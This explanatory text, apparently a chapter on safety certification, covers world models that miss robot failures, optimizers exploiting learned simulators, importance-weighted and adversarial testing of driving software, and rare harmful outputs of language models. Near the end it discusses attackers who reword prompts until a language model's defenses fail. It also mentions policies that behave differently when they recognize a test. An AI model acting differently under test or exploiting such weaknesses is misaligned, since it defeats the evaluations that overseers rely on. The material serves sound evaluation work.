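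A high correlation is enough for choosing between policies but not for certifying one. A model that overestimated every policy's success rate by 10 percentage points would still have a correlation of 1. Designers also can't count on a model's errors being in the safe direction. Veo made tasks look harder than they were, but both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made them look easier. These studies also included too few real trials to estimate rare failure rates well. Even with no failures, 90 trials would show only that a policy fails at most 3.3% of the time, and 20 trials that it fails at most 14% of the time, both at 95% confidence.

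### Models that turn failures into successes

A safety certificate depends most on how often the model shows failures that would really happen. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *World Models Dream of Success*. They altered the actions in successful robot demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early, then carried out the altered actions to see which ones failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a standard world model scored about 80% of 484 verified failures as likely successes. On a physical arm, another model's predictions looked more like success than failure in 27 of 30 failed attempts.

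A likely cause is that developers train these models mostly on successes. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a model given an instruction in which a robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails. The model generated a video of the robot lifting the carton cleanly.

Suppose a model misses 80% of a policy's failures. A simulated failure rate of 1% then means a real rate of 5%. Xu and colleagues retrained the model on verified failures, which cut the share it missed to 38% on average over four training runs. At that level, a simulated rate of 1% would mean a real rate of about 1.6%. On the physical arm, one retrained model missed 10 of 30 failures and another missed 12. But the researchers chose the failures used to measure these figures, and an optimizer could look for policies whose failures the model still misses.

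A model can miss fewer failures by becoming more pessimistic, without becoming more accurate. In the run with the lowest share of missed failures, the share of successes that the model scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On another group of tasks, the models missed only 2.5% of failures, but only because they also scored about 99% of successes as failures.

Retraining can also reduce errors in overall success rates. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that the average error, measured against a physics simulator, fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. That is good progress for comparing policies, but the remaining error is still about seven times a 1% risk level.

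### Training a policy inside the model

The gap can be much larger when an optimizer searches the model for a good policy. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt a published world model of a four-legged robot called ANYmal D, trained walking policies inside several versions of it, and tested the policies in a separate physics simulator. The robot fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes in the rebuilt versions, but in all 80 episodes when the same policies ran in the physics simulator.

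One fall in 512 independent runs would certify a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The failed policies also scored higher in their models (3.8 to 5.1) than a policy trained in the published version scored in its own (2.1), although that policy fell in only 10% of physics episodes.

Singh found two main reasons. The recordings used to train the rebuilt models contained no falls, so the models could hardly learn what leads to one. The failed policies had also moved into unfamiliar situations, about seven times as far from the recorded data as those reached by a policy that walks well.

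Singh adjusted 18 copies of the published model with data from the physics simulator. All 18 predicted the robot's movements better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk properly. Singh measured accuracy along the movements of a policy that already walked, which is weak evidence of accuracy on the movements a new policy will make during training. The audit covers one robot and one gait, with short training runs and no hardware tests, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other systems.

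Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, found the same problem in a battle game between two teams of five heroes. Kieto trained a policy only in a learned model of the game, then tested it in the real game against the built-in opponent. With simple training, the policy won no real games. Changing the rewards and the length of the imagined games raised its win rate to 34%, but the win rate collapsed within a few updates of further training, while results in the model kept improving.

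Kieto found no warning sign inside the model. During a collapse, no quantity measured in the model correlated with real wins more strongly than 0.37 in either direction. Real kills correlated with real wins at 0.84, because the policy was learning to avoid fights. A monitor using only simulated results would therefore have missed the collapse.

Training in a world model can still produce better policies. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), it raised a real robot's average success rate on four tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) found that the gain depends on the model's quality. On one group of tasks, training in the least accurate model improved success by 0.8%, and training in the most accurate one improved it by 33.4%. These results fit the example with 100 candidates, where a search can succeed if there are many good policies and the model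 misses few failures. But the robot in the first paper still failed about 25% of the time after training, so gains of this kind are not evidence for a 1% certificate.

### Penalties and ensembles

One remedy is to train several models, called an ensemble, and subtract a penalty from the policy's reward wherever their predictions disagree. This discourages policies that lead to situations where the predictions are uncertain. If five models each missed the failures of 3% of policies independently, all five would miss the same policy's failures only about once in 40 million policies. But models trained on the same recordings tend to miss the same failures. If all five miss the failures of even 1% of policies, the chance that 100 candidates include at least one such policy is 63%.

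*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses such a penalty to train ANYmal policies from recorded data, and those policies have transferred to hardware. In Singh's audit, disagreement within the ensemble ranked errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but badly underestimated their size. The estimates were too small by a factor of 6.6 one step ahead and 42 at 368 steps. Intervals of one standard deviation contained only 4.6% of outcomes, when they should contain about 68%. Designers can therefore use disagreement to keep a policy near familiar situations, but they can't add it to a certificate as a safety margin.

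The penalty also needs a suitable weight. When Singh used the original weight with a new model trained on six million simulated steps, the policy learned to end each imagined episode almost immediately, because walking brought more penalty than reward. Policies trained with the penalty in the published model did much better, but still fell in 37% of physics episodes, while the original developers' policy fell in 1 of 80.

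A more useful check was to take a policy already known to walk, run it inside each model, and see whether it still walked. Across 19 related models, the results had a correlation of about 0.8 with the quality of the policies the models produced, while short-range prediction error ranked the models partly in reverse. However, the check requires a trusted policy, and Singh warns that it may only measure how far each model had moved from the original.

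### Fresh data from the current policy

Another remedy is to keep retraining the model on what the current policy really does. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that errors in a fixed simulator build up along the trajectories the policy chooses. Retraining applies the resampling approach to the model, and its data also lag one policy behind.

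Kieto combined fresh data with a limit on how far the policy could move from the best version so far. With both, and a change to the rewards, the policy won 70.2% of 600 real games that were not used for training or selection. All of its wins came from one side of the map, but the standard opponent also never won from the other side when it played itself. With the policy's training method held fixed, using the retrained world model raised the win rate by 9.2 percentage points. The old model had predicted 1.79 times as many destroyed towers as there were in the policy's real games, while the retrained model's prediction was within 16% of the real number.

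This took about 46,000 real games, most of them used to choose between versions of the policy. Losing a game harms nobody, but 46,000 encounters between pedestrians and half-trained robots could injure people. Robots can learn some tasks from less data. *WorldSample* (2026) mixes real attempts with generated ones and reports an average real-world success rate of 82%, compared with 69% for an earlier method.

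### Checking a digital twin against records

Designers often have records of past operation, but even unlimited records can't prove that a simulator is correct without further assumptions, such as the absence of hidden confounding. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) shows this for digital twins, which are simulators of particular real processes. The paper defines a twin as correct if it predicts the right distribution of outcomes for every sequence of actions.

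Records can still prove a twin wrong. Suppose that operators ran the delivery robot at high speed in 20% of encounters, and it failed in a tenth of those. High speed and failure therefore occurred together in 2% of all encounters. If the robot had always gone fast, these would still have been failures, and the other 80% of encounters could have gone either way. The failure rate at high speed must then lie between

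0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0% = 2% and 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 100% = 82%.

A twin that predicts 1% is wrong, whatever the operators' reasons for choosing high speed, but one that predicts 3% passes the test even though the true rate could be 50%.

Cornish and colleagues extended these bounds to sequences of actions and added a statistical test that allows for limited data. They applied it to the Pulse Physiology Engine, a simulator of the human body, using records of more than 11,000 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The test covered 14 quantities, such as heart rate and blood chemistry, and found errors in 10. For instance, Pulse consistently overestimated blood sodium and underestimated skin temperature. Developers can use these results to see where to improve the simulator, and users can see which outputs to distrust.

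The test is much less useful for a policy that an optimizer has just produced. The gap between the two bounds equals the share of cases in which people acted differently from the policy. If nobody has ever tried the policy's actions, the bounds are 0% and 100%, so every twin passes. Cornish and colleagues also assume that the real process doesn't change between testing and deployment.

### What real trials cost

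The designers can avoid the model's errors by freezing the final policy and testing it in real encounters. At 95% confidence, and assuming ten minutes per trial, the required testing is as follows.

| Failure rate to certify | Trials without a failure | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 weeks, day and night |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 57 years |

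Real trials would usually expose a badly exploited model early. The policy that fails 10% of the time has a 96% chance of failing at least once in the first 30 trials. For a 1% target, then, it is sensible to use the world model to narrow down the candidates and run the real trials on the winner.

Those trials have to be new. In Kieto's project, the policy that did best in the games used for selection won 45% of them, but only 34% of games not used for selection. The same kind of luck can invalidate a certificate if the designers keep changing the policy and retesting until a version passes. If every version fails slightly more than 1% of the time, each has almost a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, and after 14 attempts the chance that at least one has passed is about 50%. Designers who want to test up to five versions can allow for this by requiring 459 trials without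 a failure from each.

They can't save trials by validating the model at the chosen policy instead. They would have to run the same encounters in the model and in reality and count the cases where only the real robot failed. Showing that this happens at most 1% of the time takes 299 pairs without such a case, as many real trials as testing the policy directly. The result would also apply only to that policy.

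Real trials can still miss later changes in people's behavior, and no number of them can bound the failure rate of a policy that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Direct testing is impractical for target failure rates near one in a million, so the designers would need a bound on the model's error that holds for whichever policy the optimizer picks. None of the robot studies described here provides such a bound.

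## Whether adversarially chosen tests can support a probability

Ordinary trials seldom produce rare failures, so testers often look for them on purpose. They may use a test generator, a program or procedure that steers the test toward dangerous cases. The certifier runs the generator and can record how likely it was to produce each case. The results can support a probability under conditions that designers can partly check. An opponent also looks for failures, but attacks the system in use and changes tactics when the system changes. Results against an opponent generally can't support a probability unless something limits what the opponent can do.

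### From test results to a failure rate

Suppose the delivery robot's testers hire actors to step toward it, and it fails in 3% of these encounters. Its failure rate with ordinary pedestrians could be much lower, because few people behave like the actors. It could also be higher if the robot's main weakness is something the actors never do. A result of no failures would be just as hard to interpret. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes studies that report failure rates without evidence that they reflect real-world outcomes.

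Importance weights let the testers estimate the probability of failure in ordinary use from the generator's cases. If a case δ has probability P(δ) in ordinary use and Q(δ) under the generator, its weight is w(δ) = P(δ)/Q(δ). The testers add up the weights of the failed cases and divide by the total number of tests. A failure that is ten times as likely under the generator as in ordinary use therefore counts as a tenth of a failure.

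For example, suppose pedestrians are equally likely to stray any distance between 0 and 1 meter, and nobody responds to the robot. A robot that leaves a clearance of 0.995 meters fails 0.5% of the time. In the tests, half of the actors copy ordinary pedestrians, and the other half always stray between 0.9 and 1 meter. Strays above 0.9 meters are then 5.5 times as common as in real life, so each gets a weight of 1/5.5. The robot fails in 2.75% of the tests, and dividing by 5.5 gives the correct 0.5%. The testers need about 3,500 encounters to estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value, compared with 19,900 with ordinary pedestrians.

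A certificate needs an upper bound as well as an estimate. If real use makes no case more than B times as likely as the generator does, no weight exceeds B, and

failure rate in use ≤ B × failure rate under the generator.

With B = 50, a certified rate of 0.1% under the generator becomes 5% in use. To certify 1% in use, the testers would need 14,978 tests without a failure, instead of 299 ordinary encounters. B can't be less than 1, because the probabilities of all cases add up to 1 under both distributions. So when no test fails, this bound never certifies a lower rate than the same number of ordinary encounters would.

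Testers can certify a lower failure rate if they know where failures can occur. If strays below 0.9 meters are certainly harmless, only the weight of 0.18 matters. A robot that passes 299 of these tests then has a certified failure rate of 0.18%. Certifying the same rate with ordinary pedestrians would take about 1,650 of them.

When some tests fail, designers need a margin for sampling error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes a weighted estimator with a guarantee for a finite number of tests, and notes that standard tools such as Hoeffding's inequality also cover weighted estimates. If no failure can have a weight above b, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of b·√(ln(1/β)/(2n)) to the estimate from n tests. With 10,000 tests and 95% confidence (β = 0.05), the margin is 0.22 percentage points for b = 0.18 and 61 percentage points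 for b = 50.

### Cases the generator never produces

If the generator can't produce some real case, no finite B exists. Suppose all the actors are adults, small children make up 0.5% of passers-by, and the robot fails with every child. The weighted estimate leaves out all these failures, however many tests the designers run.

If m is the share of real encounters that the generator can't produce, the bound becomes m plus B times the generated rate. But designers have to estimate m from ordinary encounters. If they watch 299 pedestrians and the generator could have produced all of them, they can only conclude that m is at most 1%. It is better to draw some tests from the ordinary distribution. If half of them come from it, no weight can exceed 2, but designers still need a way to sample that distribution.

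A generator that makes some failures extremely unlikely is nearly as bad as one that rules them out. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a normally distributed disturbance that causes failures in both directions. Suppose a system fails when a standard normal disturbance is above 3 or below −2, which happens 2.4% of the time. A generator centered on 3 produces values below −2 only about three times in ten million. After 10,000 tests, the estimated failure probability will almost certainly be close to 0.135%, about 18 times too low. The usual measure of sampling error won't reveal the problem, because it is calculated from the same tests.

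Arief and colleagues address this by training a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, and estimating that region's probability. This gives an upper bound on the probability of failure even if the region is too large. But their guarantee that the region misses no failure requires, roughly, that increasing a disturbance never turns a failure into a success. The example with failures in both directions doesn't meet this condition.

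### Searching for the most likely failure

Some adversarial tests are designed to find failures, not to measure how often they happen. In adaptive stress testing (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), a learning agent controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. The agent gets a reward for causing a failure and a penalty that grows with the run's distance from failure. At each step it also receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the agent learns to look for the most likely path to a failure.

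The likelihood of a failure matters because testers can almost always force one, for example by making an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, to find the most likely ways for two or three aircraft to come dangerously close.

A system's failure rate is the total probability of all its failure paths, so it can be much higher than the probability of the most likely one. Suppose one system has a single failure path with a probability of one in a million, and another has 10,000 such paths. The second system fails 1% of the time, but a perfect search for the most likely failure would find the same probability in both.

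*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the raw counts depend on the search. The team tested a commercial self-driving truck system in a simulator by adding errors to its perception of another vehicle's position during a cut-in.

| How the errors were chosen | Runs | Share with a collision |
|---|---|---|
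| At random from the noise model | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| A generative model trained on dangerous runs | 300 | 3.1% |

All three rows describe the same software, but only the first supports a claim about how often it fails. With 95% confidence, its collision rate under the noise model is at most 0.15%. That model allows errors as large as the sensor's specification permits, so the rate with a good sensor should be lower. Warner and colleagues did not reweight the other two results to estimate failure rates. They warn that adaptive stress testing tends to find many versions of the same failure. The generative model's failures were more varied and much more likely under the noise model.

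### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, combined an adversarial search with importance weights. They built a traffic simulator from recordings of human drivers. In the accelerated test, most vehicles drive normally, but at critical moments one of them may attempt a dangerous maneuver, with a probability set by a trained neural network. The simulator records each maneuver's probability in normal traffic and in the test. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio for each maneuver, and the weight of a run is the product of its ratios.

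On a simulated two-lane highway, the vehicle crashed in 0.321% of the accelerated runs and 0.0000158% of the normal ones, so each crash in the accelerated runs counted, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 accelerated runs instead of 190 million normal ones, a speedup of about 2,100 times. Across all their experiments, the speedup ranged from about a thousand to a hundred thousand times. The largest speedups came from tests of a real car surrounded by virtual traffic on two test tracks, where 156 and 117 runs were enough. They used a simplified traffic model for those tests.

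Weighted estimates can be unreliable when each weight is a product of many ratios. If a generator doubled the probability of a dangerous maneuver at each of 20 steps, weights could differ by a factor of a million, and a few runs would dominate the result. Feng and colleagues reduce this problem by changing the behavior of only one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. The problem still limits these methods in practice. Engineers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use related rare-event methods, but they said that scenarios with many variables are a major difficulty.

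The estimate is unbiased only if the generator gives a positive probability to every crash that could happen in normal traffic. One version of the method underestimated the crash rate because the generator collected its own training data. A generator that never tries a maneuver can't learn that the maneuver causes crashes, and training could even favor leaving out crashes that are hard to evaluate. Feng and colleagues fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate, unchanging rule that attempted dangerous maneuvers 1% of the time.

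"Unbiased" here means the result agrees with the simulated traffic. The weights can account for drivers who react to the vehicle from moment to moment, because each maneuver's probability depends on the current positions and speeds. But if people drive differently around automated vehicles, as the Waymo recordings suggest, the probabilities in the weights' numerator are wrong, and more tests won't correct them.

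### Newer tests of driving software

Several of the same researchers have since tried to make the simulated traffic more realistic. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let simulated drivers make mistakes, such as overlooking a neighboring car, and adjust how often each mistake occurs until the mix of crashes resembles real crash records. In Part II, they report 2.93 crashes per million miles in the simulation, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This is a good match, but a weaker test of the simulation because it was calibrated to crash data. The comparison also covers crashes between human drivers, not crashes with an automated vehicle.

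They then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the test took about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing, and that random traffic makes it harder for a developer to tune a system to the test. At the estimated crash rate, even normal simulated driving would produce a crash about every 330 miles, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the weights work for a very safe vehicle.

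The generator estimates how dangerous each maneuver is by using a model of a human driver in place of the vehicle under test. This model can miss crashes that only the automated vehicle would have, so the generator must still give ordinary maneuvers some probability. Part I describes a mixture of ordinary and dangerous maneuvers, but its printed formula includes only the dangerous ones.

The same project includes a test without weights, similar to a driving exam. It covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, and certifies a skill if the vehicle passes every case. For the cut-in skill, the researchers chose 36 cases of varying difficulty and ran each three times. Autoware passed them all, so it was certified for the skill at a stated confidence level of 95%.

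This confidence depends on the researchers' assumption that a vehicle that passes one case would pass all similar cases within a certain distance, which is shorter for harder cases. If the 36 cases had been random draws from traffic, passing them all would show only that the failure rate is at most 8%, with 95% confidence. The differences between the study's two versions are a reason for caution. Autoware passed six of the 14 skills in each version, but the verdicts on four skills differ. In unprotected left turns, for example, it passed all 53 cases in the earlier version and crashed 2.6% of the time in the later one, which used 91 cases.

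### Rare answers from language models

Importance weights also work for language models, because a model's own probabilities show how likely it was to produce a given answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. It samples answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Estimating a probability of about one in 10,000 took 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

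Mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the copy's at each word ensures that the copy can produce every answer. However, the largest possible weight, meaning the ratio of an answer's probability under the original model to its probability under the mixture, still grows with the length of the answer. If half of the mixture comes from the original model, this ratio can be as high as 1,024 after ten words. Switching back to the original model after the first few words stops this growth.

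Estimating rare failures over many different inputs is harder. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. At these levels, a weighted search over inputs often finds no input that triggers the event, so it estimates zero even though the true probability is positive. The paper's method instead divides the event into easier steps. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, might become nine steps with a probability of 10% each. In tests on small models, this often gave better estimates than the strongest earlier method when over- and underestimates counted about equally. But the steps are through the model's internal states, so the estimate can only be as accurate as the distribution fitted to those states.

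In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without a separate generator, and repeatedly shift sampling effort toward unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the rare event.

All of these methods need a fixed distribution, either of a model's answers to one prompt or of the prompts themselves. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one prompt is therefore little help in predicting how likely the model is to give a harmful answer to someone who keeps rewording it.

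### When the opponent reacts to the defense

When an opponent chooses the cases, the probability of each case depends on the defense x. The importance weight of a case δ is therefore P_x(δ)/Q(δ), which changes with x. Designers can't calculate the new weights from old attacks, because a new defense gives the opponent a reason to try something else.

The bound with B doesn't help either. Suppose a generator produces a particular successful attack once in 100,000 tests. An opponent who discovers it can use it every time, so B must be at least 100,000, and the bound on the failure rate rises to 100%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that language model defenses that perform well against fixed sets of attacks often do much worse against attackers who adapt to them.

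One reply is to set limits on what the opponent can do and prove safety within them. Nasr and colleagues note that security researchers typically define formal security over all attackers within stated computing limits. For the robot, a worst-case proof based on physical limits already covers every prankster without needing a probability. A similar approach protects every case within a radius of each sample, but an attacker can replace a whole prompt with one far from every sample.

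A limit on the number of attempts can support a probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability at most p, whatever happened in earlier attempts, then the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is at most kp. This works for someone who can only repeat the same prompt, because the model's answers to it have a fixed distribution. If p is one in 10,000, the chance that at least one of a thousand repetitions succeeds is at most 10%. For someone who rewords the prompt after each refusal, p would have to be at least the success probability of the most effective wording, which a random sample of wordings doesn't reveal. The designers must also be able to enforce the limit, for instance against people who open many accounts.

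Designers can also limit the share of encounters that involve an opponent. If that share is at most a, the overall failure rate is at most ε + a, even if every opponent succeeds. With a 1% certificate and one prankster in 200 encounters, the failure rate is at most 1.5%. This argument is reasonable for a robot on a pavement, where each prank takes a person some time, but much weaker for an online service, where one person can automate millions of requests.

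Game models describe what opponents want and what they lose by attacking. Suppose ordinary pedestrians never stray more than 1 meter, and pranksters will go at most 30 centimeters further to bother the robot. A clearance of 1.3 meters is then enough. The guarantee fails if someone will go 50 centimeters further, and opponents have an incentive to look for moves the model leaves out. Zhu and Han's guardrail depends on a similar description of its attackers. Such models are useful for comparing defenses, but to get a failure rate from one, designers also need to know how common each type of opponent is.

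The remaining reply is to certify the system again after each new attack. This resembles resampling, but there is no reason to expect the opponent's changes to shrink from round to round. A prankster who always steps 2 millimeters past the current clearance will defeat each new clearance until the clearance reaches a physical limit. Repeated certification can still shorten the time an attack works if the designers notice the attack. If they review every incident within a day and take another day to repair the system, a visible attack lasts about two days. That may be acceptable for spam, but not for an attack that can kill someone on its first use.

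### What a clean search shows

An adversarial test that finds nothing shows that a search of a certain strength found no failure. Lee and colleagues note that such searches generally can't prove that no failures exist. How reassuring a clean result is depends on how often the search would find a failure if one existed.

How often an adversarial search finds failures can vary greatly even with the same method. Warner and colleagues' stress-testing agent caused collisions in 96% of its training runs with the default settings. When they made its learning rate about three times higher or six times lower, the share fell to 3%, though the truck software was the same. Against a somewhat safer truck, a badly tuned agent might have found no collisions.

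Testers should therefore report how many attempts they made, what they knew about the defense, and whether they could adapt to it. They can also plant known faults to measure how well their search finds them. Suppose the search finds 45 of 50 planted faults, and the designers think there is an even chance that the system has one similar fault left. If the search finds no unplanted fault, that chance falls to about 9%. This is the probability that such a fault exists, not the rate at which the system will fail, and an opponent who searches for longer may still find a fault the testers missed.
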